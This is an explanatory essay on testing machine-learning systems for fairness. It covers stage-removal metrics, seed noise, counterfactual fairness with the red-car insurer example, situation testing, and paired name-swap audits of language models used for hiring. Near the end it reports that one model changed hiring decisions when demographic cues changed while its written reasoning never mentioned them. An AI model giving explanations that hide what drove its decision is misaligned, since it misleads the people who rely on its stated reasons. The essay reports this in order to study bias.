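Although Biswas and Rajan present the parity-based metric as a property of one stage, it is equal to the change that the stage makes to the whole pipeline's statistical parity difference. In any group, the number of people with favourable predictions under P is the number under P*, plus those who gained one, minus those who lost one. Dividing by the size of the group gives

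P(Ŷ(P) = 1 | group) − P(Ŷ(P*) = 1 | group) = (G − L)/n

Subtracting the men's version of this equation from the women's gives the stage metric on the right. On the left, the terms for P make up the full pipeline's statistical parity difference, and the terms for P* make up that of the reduced pipeline. So

stage metric = SPD(P) − SPD(P*)

where SPD is the statistical parity difference. In the bank example, suppose the full pipeline approves 50 women and 70 men. Without the stage it would approve 48 women and 74 men. The difference is then −0.20 with the stage and −0.26 without it, and the change is 0.06, as before.

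A tester can therefore compute the metric from four approval rates, without matching anyone's two predictions. Matching is needed only to find the impact set. If a stage changes 20 women's predictions from rejection to approval and 20 other women's from approval to rejection, the metric is zero, but the impact set contains all 40.

Biswas and Rajan nevertheless report that a stage's fairness and the change in the whole pipeline's fairness diverge in some cases, including two pipelines for the Adult income data. For the parity-based metric, this is algebraically impossible if both numbers come from the same predictions for the same people. The numbers could differ if they came from separate training runs, or if a stage that drops rows also removed people from the test data, so that P and P* made predictions for different sets of people. The code might also calculate something slightly different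 from the printed formula. Whatever the explanation, the divergence is not evidence that stages have local unfairness that disappears in the whole pipeline.

Stages can interact, however. The following figures are invented:

| Stages in the pipeline | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.12 |
| Only stage A | −0.08 |
| Only stage B | −0.10 |
| Both | −0.09 |

Removing only A from the full pipeline gives A a metric of 0.01, and removing only B gives B a metric of −0.01. These add up to zero, although the two stages together improve the difference by 0.03. The stages' shares add up to 0.03 only if the tester removes the stages one after another, and each share then depends on the order of removal.

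Biswas and Rajan use such combinations to choose a later stage that offsets the unfairness of an earlier one. *Data Preparation for Fairness-Performance Trade-Offs* (2024) sets out a plan for a similar tool, FATE, which would select ordinary steps such as scaling and sampling for both fairness and performance. Because stages interact, such a tool has to test whole combinations rather than rank the stages separately and combine the best ones.

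### How many predictions change when nothing is removed

The method attributes every changed prediction to the removed stage, but retraining a model can change its predictions even if the pipeline stays the same. Many training programs make random choices, such as the order in which a neural network processes the records or the columns that each tree in a forest can use. A number called the seed determines these choices.

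Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, retrained a small neural network with a new seed and changed nothing else. This changed the decisions for 6.0%, 3.4%, 3.6% and 8.0% of people on four tasks (income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission), and it changed 6 of 60 audit verdicts. When they kept the trained network and changed only the precision of the arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics processors, at most three decisions changed on any task, out of tens of thousands, so differences between runs of a finished model explain almost none of the effect.

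The credit example's 1.1% and 3.6% are about this size. They count only moves from good to bad, so they should be compared with roughly half of each retraining figure, or 1.7% to 4.0%. The comparison is rough because the datasets and models differ, but it shows that a stage with no effect could produce numbers like these.

The variation can be much larger. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on random resamples of the same training data and measured self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree about a given person. If B₁ of B models make a favourable prediction and B₀ make an unfavourable one, it is

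1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

A self-consistency of 1 means all the models agree, and about 0.5 means they are evenly split. The formula needs no labels. For random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) trained on the COMPAS data, about half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. Two of these forests would therefore disagree on roughly 20% of people or more. Resampling the data changes a model more than changing the seed does, so this figure probably overestimates the noise in a test that always uses the same training records.

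Cooper and colleagues also found that most benchmark datasets looked close to fair once they combined many models and made no predictions for people on whom the models disagreed. They conclude that earlier studies, which often compared only a handful of models, may have mistaken random variation for unfairness. A study that removes a processing stage and compares the predictions could make the same mistake.

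People close to the decision threshold are the most likely to get a different prediction. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) considers all the models whose error is within a set tolerance of the best possible one. If p is a person's true probability of a favourable outcome and the threshold is 0.5, the chance that one of these models reverses the best prediction for that person is

1 / (1 + exp(C × |2p − 1|))

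where C depends on the dataset and the tolerance. If C is 10, the chance is 50% for someone exactly at the threshold, 12% for someone with a p of 0.6 and 2% for someone with a p of 0.7.

The noise can also differ between groups. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reports that the order of the training data influences variation in group fairness the most, and that predictions change most often for the smallest groups. But on the Adult data, Cooper and colleagues found more disagreement about men, the larger group. A tester who removed a useless stage from that pipeline would tend to find more men than women in the impact set and might conclude that the stage mainly affects men.

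Some pipelines give almost the same results with every random seed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports on a method for correcting an early-warning system's predictions. The method trains a logistic regression with a randomized solver. Across 20 seeds, every group measure for gender and residency stayed the same to within rounding error. The correction for age changed 86 predictions in 19 runs and 87 in the other. A logistic regression usually has a single best solution, which the solver reaches from almost any starting point, so a noise estimate from a neural network or a random forest doesn't apply to it.

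### Comparing the change with a baseline

The tester can measure the noise by training the same pipeline several times. Suppose a person gets a favourable prediction in a share p of runs with the stage and a share q of runs without it. One run of each version will disagree about that person with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs of the full pipeline disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the reduced pipeline with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two from the expression above leaves

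(p − q)²

The disagreement due to the stage is zero only if the stage makes no difference to the person's chance of a favourable prediction. Suppose that chance is 60% with the stage and 50% without it. A run with the stage and a run without it will disagree 50% of the time, but two runs of the same version will disagree 49% of the time on average, so only 1 percentage point of the disagreement is due to the stage. A single comparison has a 50% chance of putting this person in the impact set, and it would do so almost as often if the tester had removed nothing.

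Using the same seed for both versions doesn't reliably prevent chance differences between the models. If the stage adds or removes columns, the same random numbers will select different columns for each tree, so the models will differ by chance as well as because of the removed stage.

Averaging the ten runs in Biswas and Rajan's study helps with the stage metrics, because random gains and losses tend to cancel. Suppose the statistical parity difference varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. A tester comparing one run of each version should ignore any change below about 5.5 points, which is 1.96 × √2 × 2. Averaging ten runs of each lowers this threshold to about 1.8 points, so the 2.5-point shift in the credit example would be noticeable with ten runs but not with one. Averaging does not help with the size of the impact set, because a random change in either direction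 adds to it.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) made this kind of comparison for speech recognition in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They trained a model at three levels of audio compression, with the same three seeds at each level, and measured the gap in error rates between groups. For ethnicity, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation in the gap and compression explained 8.3%. Compression explained 87.5% of the variation for gender and 90.8% for age. The effect of compression was therefore mostly obscured by variation between seeds for ethnicity, but clearly visible for gender and age. The error rate on familiar data varied by only 0.04 points across six seeds, so it did not reveal how much the gap could depend on the seed.

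They also estimated how many runs a reliable comparison would take. It would take five runs of each design for ethnicity, and 94 for accent, to detect a difference of 0.5 in the ratio of the worst-served group's error rate to the best-served group's. They based these estimates on six seeds and consider them accurate only to an order of magnitude. With more varied training data and about twice as much of it, the seed mattered less than compression on most measures, so the baseline has to be measured on the pipeline under test.

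### Whether a finding holds on similar data

Repeated training shows whether a stage matters for one dataset and one set of choices, but researchers often prepare the same data differently. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) examined nine papers that used the Bank Marketing data and found seven combinations of dataset version, protected attribute and way of dividing people by age. Two papers that report the effect of scaling on "the Bank data" may therefore describe different experiments. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduces a common testing framework, FairPrep, partly because small changes in preparation can alter the results.

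In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) search for datasets that resemble the original but on which a recommended practice fails. They express the practice as a rule, such as "leaving out sex reduces the equal opportunity difference", and use causal discovery algorithms to find graphs that fit the original data. In one set of graphs for the Adult data, the algorithm could not determine the direction of two arrows, including the one between gender and occupation, so up to four graphs were possible.

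For each graph, the method estimates 1,000 models with slightly different causal strengths and generates new datasets from them, rejecting records too unlike the real ones. It trains a classifier on each dataset with and without the practice, and searches for two datasets that give opposite answers. If the search finds none before time runs out, the practice counts as robust.

They retested Biswas and Rajan's findings on feature selection in this way. The table shows the most extreme changes in the equal opportunity difference for logistic regression. A positive number means feature selection made the model less fair.

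| Data | SelectKBest | SelectFpr | SelectPercentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | −0.08 to 0.23 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.44 to 0.29 |
| COMPAS | −0.04 to 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.08 |
| Law school | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Heart disease | −0.14 to 0.10 | −0.14 to 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.06 |

SelectFpr holds up best overall, but not for heart disease, and on the Adult data it can make the model noticeably less fair. SelectKBest and SelectPercentile can push fairness in either direction on all four datasets. On the original Adult data, without any generated neighbours, SelectKBest and SelectFpr had no measurable effect and SelectPercentile changed the difference by only −0.02. A developer who tested only the original data would therefore have seen no sign of the problem. (For the Bank data, the paper's text reports a rise of 0.15 and a fall of 0.36 with SelectPercentile,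 whereas its results table has a rise of 0.96 and a fall of 0.06.)

The largest changes may not matter much in practice. By default, SelectPercentile keeps a tenth of the columns, which is one of the ten in the Adult data. In the case where it reduced the equal opportunity difference by 0.44, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.5. A model that makes hardly any favourable predictions for either group has a small gap between them. The search also looks for the worst case among thousands of generated datasets, so chance could produce some of the small reversals, such as those of a few hundredths for COMPAS.

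Monjezi and colleagues also tested two methods that adjust a model's predictions after training. Threshold Optimizer, which uses different cut-offs for different groups, was robust in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and classifier, and Calibrated Equalized Odds was robust in 2 of 15. They found no settings of logistic regression that consistently made it fair or unfair, since a setting with a large effect under one causal graph could have little effect under another.

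Every generated record has an outcome, so the search always has labels for computing the equal opportunity difference. But those outcomes come from models fitted to the recorded ones, and Monjezi and colleagues assume that the data has no hidden common causes. If the COMPAS records reflect heavier policing of one group, the generated neighbours will too, and a practice could pass on all of them even though their labels are wrong in the same way as the recorded ones.

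## Where equal predictions and causal counterfactuals give opposite verdicts

An input swap and a test of counterfactual fairness both compare two predictions for the same person. The swap changes one entry on a form, while the causal test also changes everything that the protected attribute affects. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer for which the two tests reach opposite verdicts because of this difference.

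### The red car

The insurer wants to predict drivers' accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to choose red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

To put numbers on this, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, with mean 0 and variance 1. A is 1 for members of the group, who make up half of all drivers, and 0 for everyone else, and it is independent of U. X is a score for how red the car is, and Y is the accident rate compared with the average:

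X = U + A

Y = U

The insurer knows X and A but not U. If it leaves race out and fits a straight line to past accidents, the slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. That is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Since X averages 0.5, the intercept is −0.4, and the rule is Ŷ = 0.8X − 0.4. If the insurer includes race, the regression recovers aggressiveness exactly, and the rule is Ŷ = X − A.

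Consider a driver in the group whose car scores 2. The table applies both tests to her.

| Step | A | X | 0.8X − 0.4 | X − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prediction | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Input swap: set A to 0 and keep X | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| **Change under the swap** | | | **0** | **1** |
| Abduction: work out U = X − A = 1 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Action and prediction: set A to 0, so X = 1 + 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
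| **Change in the counterfactual** | | | **−0.8** | **0** |

The changes are the same size for every driver. The rule that ignores race passes the swap test but fails the causal test, and the rule that uses race does the opposite.

The swap measures whether the program uses its entry for race, while the causal test measures whether belonging to the group affects the prediction by any route, including the choice of car. Under the race-blind rule, each member of the group gets a prediction 0.8 higher than she would have gotten outside the group, although her accident rate would have been the same.

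The other rule fails the swap because the swapped form describes a different driver. Someone outside the group whose car scores 2 has an aggressiveness of 2, not 1, and will have more accidents, so the insurer is right to predict a higher rate for that person.

### Why no useful rule passes both tests

Any linear rule for this insurer has the form

Ŷ = wX + vA + c

Changing A from 0 to 1 on the form, with X held fixed, changes the prediction by v. Changing A in the world also raises X by 1, so the prediction changes by w + v. A rule passes the form test if v = 0 and the causal test if v = −w. It passes both only if w and v are both zero, so it predicts the same accident rate for everyone. The two tests would always agree if A had no effect on X.

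Kusner and colleagues go further and argue that any predictor based only on X is counterfactually unfair here unless it is constant. (A function that repeated itself exactly with every whole point of X would be an exception, but no insurer would use one.)

Including the protected attribute is not a general cure, though. It works here because race doesn't affect accidents. Kusner and colleagues contrast this with a university that predicts its students' success after graduation, where discrimination affects both their academic records and their later careers. Suppose A is 1 for men, and being a man adds 1 point to a student's record and half a point to later success:

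X = U + A

Y = U + 0.5A

A regression on both inputs learns the rule Ŷ = X − 0.5A, which predicts success perfectly. If a tester changes a woman's entry to "man", her prediction falls by 0.5. If she had actually been a man, it would have been 0.5 higher. The two tests therefore give opposite answers about which sex the program favours. The rule gives women higher predictions than men with the same record because they did as well despite a disadvantage, but it also lowers women's predictions to account for the discrimination they are expected to face after they graduate.

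### Two kinds of comparison person

A similar choice arises in discrimination law, where a complainant usually has to point to a comparator, someone whom the decision-maker treated better. Alvarez and Ruggieri distinguish two kinds of comparator: one who matches the complainant in everything except the protected attribute, and one who has the record the complainant would have had without the effects of that attribute.

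In one hypothetical case, a university refuses Clara tenure because she has published only 12 papers. It also refused Mike, who has 12 papers, so comparing her with him, as an input swap does, defeats her discrimination claim. Vincent has 18 papers and has tenure. If Clara would have published about six more papers had she not been a mother, the causal counterfactual compares her with Vincent instead, which supports her claim.

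This comparison depends on an estimate that motherhood reduced Clara's output by six papers. If the reduction were only two, she would need to be compared with a man who had 14, and the decisions about Mike and Vincent would not settle her case. Alvarez and Ruggieri consider neither kind of comparator wrong. They regard the choice as a moral judgement about who counts as similar, and think matching on everything except the protected attribute can help detect direct discrimination.

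The European legal terms for disparate treatment and disparate impact are direct and indirect discrimination. In principle, a decision-maker can justify only indirect discrimination. The race-blind rule would expose the insurer to a claim of indirect discrimination. The counterfactually fair rule gives two drivers with the same car different predictions according to their race, so it would expose the insurer to a claim of direct discrimination.

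### Counterfactual situation testing

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) turned the adjusted comparison into a test that a court or regulator could run on a dataset of decisions. A standard situation test starts with one woman and compares how often the bank refused the women and the men in the data who are most like her. Their version chooses the women in the same way, but uses a causal model to work out what the first woman's record would have been as a man, and chooses men who resemble that record.

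In the simulated data, for example, a woman earns $35,000 and has $7,048 in her account. The model estimates that as a man she would have earned $50,796 and had $13,852. The simulated bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000, so it would refuse her in both cases. For many other women, the adjustment changes the decision.

The table shows how many people each version identified as possible victims of discrimination. The law school rows come from *Mutatis Mutandis*, in which Alvarez and Ruggieri applied an invented admission rule to real applicants' grades and test scores.

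| Data | People in each comparison group | Standard test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated loans, women | 15 | 55 | 288 |
| Simulated loans, women | 50 | 84 | 342 |
| Simulated loans, women | 100 | 107 | 395 |
| Law school, non-white applicants | 25 | 40 | 296 |
| Law school, non-white applicants | 100 | 64 | 400 |
| Law school, women | 25 | 117 | 106 |
| Law school, women | 100 | 258 | 296 |

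For race, the counterfactual version found more than six times as many cases. For sex in the law school data, it found slightly fewer cases with groups of 25 and slightly more with groups of 100. This fits the earlier finding that sex has little effect on grades and test scores in the causal model for this data.

The simulated bank's rule uses only salary and balance, so changing the sex on a form would never change a decision. But a direct test of counterfactual fairness found that 376 women, 22% of the women in the simulation, were refused a loan they would have got if they had been men. The simulation gave women lower salaries and balances, and the bank refused 60.9% of them. If they had been men, it would have refused 38.7%, close to its refusal rate of 39.2% for men.

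The standard test's 55 cases are harder to interpret because they must come from imperfect matches. This bank always gives a man and a woman with the same salary and balance the same decision, so comparing exact matches would have found no cases. Imperfect matching would also help to explain why the number rises as the groups get larger and include less similar people. The law school's admission rule ignores race and sex too, so its standard-test cases have the same weakness.

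The loan figures also count any difference in refusal rates, even one extra refusal among 15 women. The law school figures count only differences that were statistically significant at the 95% level, so they are less likely to be due to chance. But a difference can be statistically significant even if the causal model is wrong. If the model overstates how much race lowers test scores, it will match non-white applicants with white applicants whose scores are too high, and find too many cases.

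Alvarez and Ruggieri also report that their test detects discrimination in cases that pass counterfactual fairness. When they added each woman and her counterfactual self to the groups of 15, the test flagged 420 women, including all 376 who failed counterfactual fairness. They list five of the other 44, and in each of these cases the bank approved everyone in the male group, including the woman's counterfactual self. Since the woman passed counterfactual fairness, the bank must have approved her too. In one case, it approved her but refused 12 of the 16 women in her group. This may be a useful warning about how the bank treats women like her, but it is weak evidence that the bank wronged her personally.

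### Discrimination in opposite directions

Galhotra and colleagues' objection that counterfactual fairness can miss discrimination against women in some cases and men in others applies only to criteria that compare averages. The earlier loan program, which approves women with high incomes and men with high savings, approves half of the possible forms for each sex. But if sex affects neither income nor savings, the causal test flags the same four forms as the input swap, because counterfactual fairness has to hold for each record.

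Effects in opposite directions could still cancel among people who share a record but have different background factors. This can't happen if the program always returns the same output for the same record, because everyone with that record then has the same actual prediction, and the definition requires all their counterfactual predictions to match it.

Equal predictions and causal counterfactuals can give opposite verdicts if the decision also depends on something outside the record, such as an interview. Suppose half of the women with a certain record would get the job only as women, and the other half only as men. Their chance of getting the job is 50% either way, so the definition of counterfactual fairness is satisfied, although every one of these women would have received the opposite decision as a man. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version that rules this out by requiring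 each person's actual and counterfactual predictions to be equal with probability 1. They prefer the original, partly because a program that adds fresh random noise to each prediction would fail the stricter version even if the noise had nothing to do with race.

### Equal but wrong

Neither test uses the true outcome. If the red-car insurer predicted the average accident rate for everyone, it would pass both with a mean squared error of 1, compared with 0.2 for the race-blind rule. The rule Ŷ = A − X has a mean squared error of 4 and predicts the most accidents for the most careful drivers, but it passes the causal test because it depends only on aggressiveness. The rule Ŷ = 0.4 − 0.8X ranks the cars in the wrong order but passes the swap test. To reject these rules, a tester needs accident records or other evidence of the drivers' real risk.

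A program can also make the same prediction for a woman and a man for different reasons. The loan program approves a woman with high income and high savings because of her income, but would approve a man with the same income and savings because of his savings. Swapping the sex on this form doesn't change the decision. Swapping it on all eight possible forms would change the decision on at least one, because a program that gives women and men the same output on every possible form must be using the same rule for both. The problem therefore matters most when a tester checks only a sample of forms, or sees only the final decisions, not the scores behind them.

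Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, tried to measure how often this happens in credit decisions. They matched each applicant with a real person from the other group who had similar finances and the same recorded outcome. They then compared the two people's predictions using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input pushed a prediction up or down from a reference point. On the German Credit data, an ordinary neural network gave 68% of applicants the same prediction as their match but for different reasons. With three methods designed to make outcomes fairer, the share rose to about 90%. Popoola and Sheppard explain that these methods make the predictions agree but not the reasons behind them.

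These shares probably overstate how often the models apply different standards to women and men. The matching on German Credit used seven of the 20 inputs and left out savings and length of employment. Suppose a model gives everyone one point for each unit of savings and one for each unit of employment. An applicant with high savings and a match with long employment could get the same score, and the method would classify the reasons for their scores as completely different, although the model used one formula for both. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between the matched people can affect the measure, and they do not claim that the matches are causal counterfactuals. Matching on recorded outcomes also brings back the problem of biased or missing labels.

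They also trained a model with a penalty for inconsistent reasons. With this penalty alone, the share of applicants with the same prediction but different reasons fell from 70% to 21%, and the gap in error rates between women and men fell to exactly zero. They suggest that consistent reasoning leads to fairer outcomes, but the model had probably stopped distinguishing between applicants, which is an easy way to pass tests that reward equality. In the German Credit data, 70% of applicants are good risks, so a model that called everyone a good risk would have no gap in error rates and an F1 score of 2 × 0.7 / 1.7, or 0.8235, the same F1 score they report.

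### Swaps and counterfactuals written by a language model

A tester without a causal model can ask a language model what else would be different if a person's protected attribute were different. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, compared this method with changing the attribute alone. They used a dataset on urinary tract infections (UTIs) in young children and the COMPAS records on reoffending. For each record, they made one version in which only race changed, and asked a small language model to write another as if the person's race had been different. They told the model to change other features only if race could plausibly affect them, and to avoid stereotypes.

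They used these pairs to correct TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. They measured how the activity in one layer differed between the original and altered records, then shifted that activity to counteract the difference, without retraining the network. The table shows how each correction changed the measured effect of race on predicted probabilities. Negative numbers are improvements.

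| Source of the correction | Tested on | Effect of race | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps, UTI data | UTI | −0.154 | −5.5 |
| Swaps, UTI data | COMPAS | −0.089 | −4.3 |
| Swaps, COMPAS data | UTI | −0.125 | −1.0 |
| Swaps, COMPAS data | COMPAS | +0.165 | −2.5 |
| Written counterfactuals, UTI data | UTI | −0.021 | 0.0 |
| Written counterfactuals, UTI data | COMPAS | −0.018 | −2.0 |
| Written counterfactuals, COMPAS data | UTI | −0.088 | 0.0 |
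| Written counterfactuals, COMPAS data | COMPAS | −0.046 | −0.6 |

Corrections based on swaps usually reduced the effect more, but in one case they increased it, and they tended to lower accuracy more. The accuracy losses of 0.6, 1.0 and 2.5 points were within the range of chance. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a swap can create unrealistic records, so the correction may partly reflect their strangeness rather than race. They also note that the comparison is imperfect because the two sets of pairs differed in size and only the written pairs were filtered.

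That filter compared the language model's rewritten records with a causal graph that an algorithm had learned from the same data. It rejected 31.9% of the rewritten records for the UTI data and 22.8% for COMPAS, so the effects of race implied by those records often conflicted with the graph. The graph may also be wrong, because the algorithm assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes, and all seven UTI predictors are yes-or-no variables, which fit a linear model poorly. A rewritten record that passes the filter is therefore consistent with one estimated graph, but may still be a bad guess about how a child's symptoms or a defendant's record would have differed.

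## Audits of language models with paired inputs

A language model that screens job applications takes each résumé as text, which often has no entry for race or sex that a tester could change. The tester can instead change a cue to race or sex, usually the applicant's name. A paired audit submits applications that are identical except for such a cue and compares the decisions. Economists ran paired audits on human employers long before anyone ran them on language models.

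### Field experiments on employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They picked names that were far more common among babies of one race and asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly chose one of each to carry a distinctively Black name.

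Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Nobody knew which applicants would have done the job well, but random assignment gave both sets of names equally good résumés, so résumé quality could not explain the gap.

However, employers treated the two groups equally for 1,166 of the 1,323 advertisements, or 88%. For 1,103 of those they called nobody, which is weak evidence of how they would choose between two applicants they liked. For the remaining 157 advertisements, employers favoured White applicants in 111 cases and Black applicants in 46.

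In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the experiment with more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one Black name and one White name. Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, which is 9% of the average rate for Black applicants. The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies.

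The average gender gap was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Pooling all the companies would have hidden these differences.

### Why only unequal pairs count

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the same design to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a Black name and the other a White name. The model was given one profile at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs.

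Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which only the candidate with the White name got a "yes", and c the number in which only the candidate with the Black name did. When both candidates get the same answer, the pair adds equally to the two groups' totals and cancels out of the difference. The gap between the groups is therefore

(b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, in favour of White names.

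McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce such an imbalance. If the model had no overall preference, each of the 1,396 unequal pairs would be like the toss of a fair coin. We would expect about 698 to go each way, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that. The usual formula includes a small correction because the counts are whole numbers:

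χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The 22,628 pairs with equal decisions do not appear in the formula and affect only the size of the gap, because they count toward n.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each advertisement appears in four pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

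McNemar's test detects a preference for one group, but it can miss an effect of names that favors neither group. If 700 pairs had favored each group, the statistic would be almost zero, although the name would have changed the decision in 1,400 pairs. The gap between groups corresponds to the group score in Themis, and the share of pairs with unequal decisions to the causal score.

### Fourteen models, and a change of direction

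GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Gao and colleagues describe its gap as larger than the one in the field experiment on large companies, which they give as 1.6 points. The experiment's published figure is 2.1 points, so the two gaps are almost the same.

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, although two of these results would not remain significant after correcting for tests on 14 models. The other four had no significant gap. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, ten later models favoured women by up to 5.80 points, and two had no significant gap.

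The table compares GPT-3.5 with two later models, the ones with the most and the fewest unequal pairs. The separate counts for these two models follow from each model's gap and total number of unequal pairs.

| Model | "Yes" only to the White name | "Yes" only to the Black name | Share of unequal pairs | Gap in favour of White names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 |
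| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 |

Every later model gave unequal answers to at least 547 pairs, including the four with no significant average gap. All 14 models fail hundreds of times if the test oracle requires equal answers for both names, but those four pass if it only requires that the average gap not be significant.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models towards minority names and then towards neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and because GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023, they can't show that it was typical of its time.

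### An audit that found no gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to test whether an audit's result depends on how the question is posed. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side.

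Each of four groups of applicants was compared with White applicants in three fields and three formats (a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking of four candidates). None of these 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. For yes-or-no decisions in hiring, the gap was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

The two studies differ in several ways:

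| | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Hiring | Hiring, lending and triage |
| Answers | Yes or no | Rating, yes or no, or ranking |
| Applications | Four new pairs for each of about 6,000 advertisements | 12 fixed profiles in each field |
| Groups signalled by names | Black and White | Black, White, Hispanic and Asian |
| Main analysis | Each model separately | All five models together |

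The second study pooled its results across five models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both studies included Qwen3.5-397B, and Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. If the other four models had no gap, a gap of that size would move the pooled figure by only about 0.2 points, too little for the second study to detect.

The choice of applications also affects the result. A name can change a yes-or-no answer only if the candidate is close to the model's threshold, and 12 profiles may include few borderline cases. With thousands of different advertisements, more candidates are likely to be near the threshold.

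In the second study, a candidate's position in the list had an effect comparable to that of race. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect on the same outcome. The difference between these two effects was within the range of chance.

The direction of the position effect depends on the test. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four other models pairs of résumés, one of which was clearly stronger. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. When it came first, two of them picked the weaker résumé more often. An auditor therefore can't assume that the first candidate always benefits, and has to try every order or balance the orders across groups.

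### Realistic details bring out a gap

The prompts in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit were deliberately minimal, while a company's own software would give the model more information. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with altered names and an instruction not to discriminate. The gaps between groups were small with a simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks then added the kind of detail a company might include: its name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

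These additions produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, even with the instruction not to discriminate still in place. For Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates, as they did in most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested.

Praise of diversity in the culture description from Meta, the owner of Facebook, was one possible reason, but removing it made little difference. Asking for written reasoning before the decision eliminated the racial gap in three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%. A model can therefore pass with one prompt and fail with another for the same decision.

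For 63 résumés, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the demographic cue changed, but race and gender never appeared in its written reasoning. Comparing the two decisions revealed the cue's influence, which someone reading either explanation alone would have missed.

### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also intervened inside the models. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, with activations for male and female candidates tending to lie at different points along it.

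The method finds this direction and moves every candidate to the same point on it. For each layer:

1. Average the activations for texts about each of the two groups, which gives r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Calculate the midpoint between the groups along u:

 m = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u)

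4. Replace each new activation v with

 v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

The product v·u measures how far the activation v lies along the direction u. If the two groups average 6 and 2, the midpoint m is 4. A candidate at 5.5 moves back by 1.5 and one at 1 moves forward by 3, so both end up at 4, and the other components of their activations stay the same. In causal terms, this sets an internal variable to a fixed value, do(v·u = m), instead of changing the name on the résumé.

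Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and gender using a synthetic dataset, then applied the edits while the models judged real résumés. All the measured gaps fell below 2.5 points, and most below 1 point. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so they could use it on four open models but not on commercial ones.

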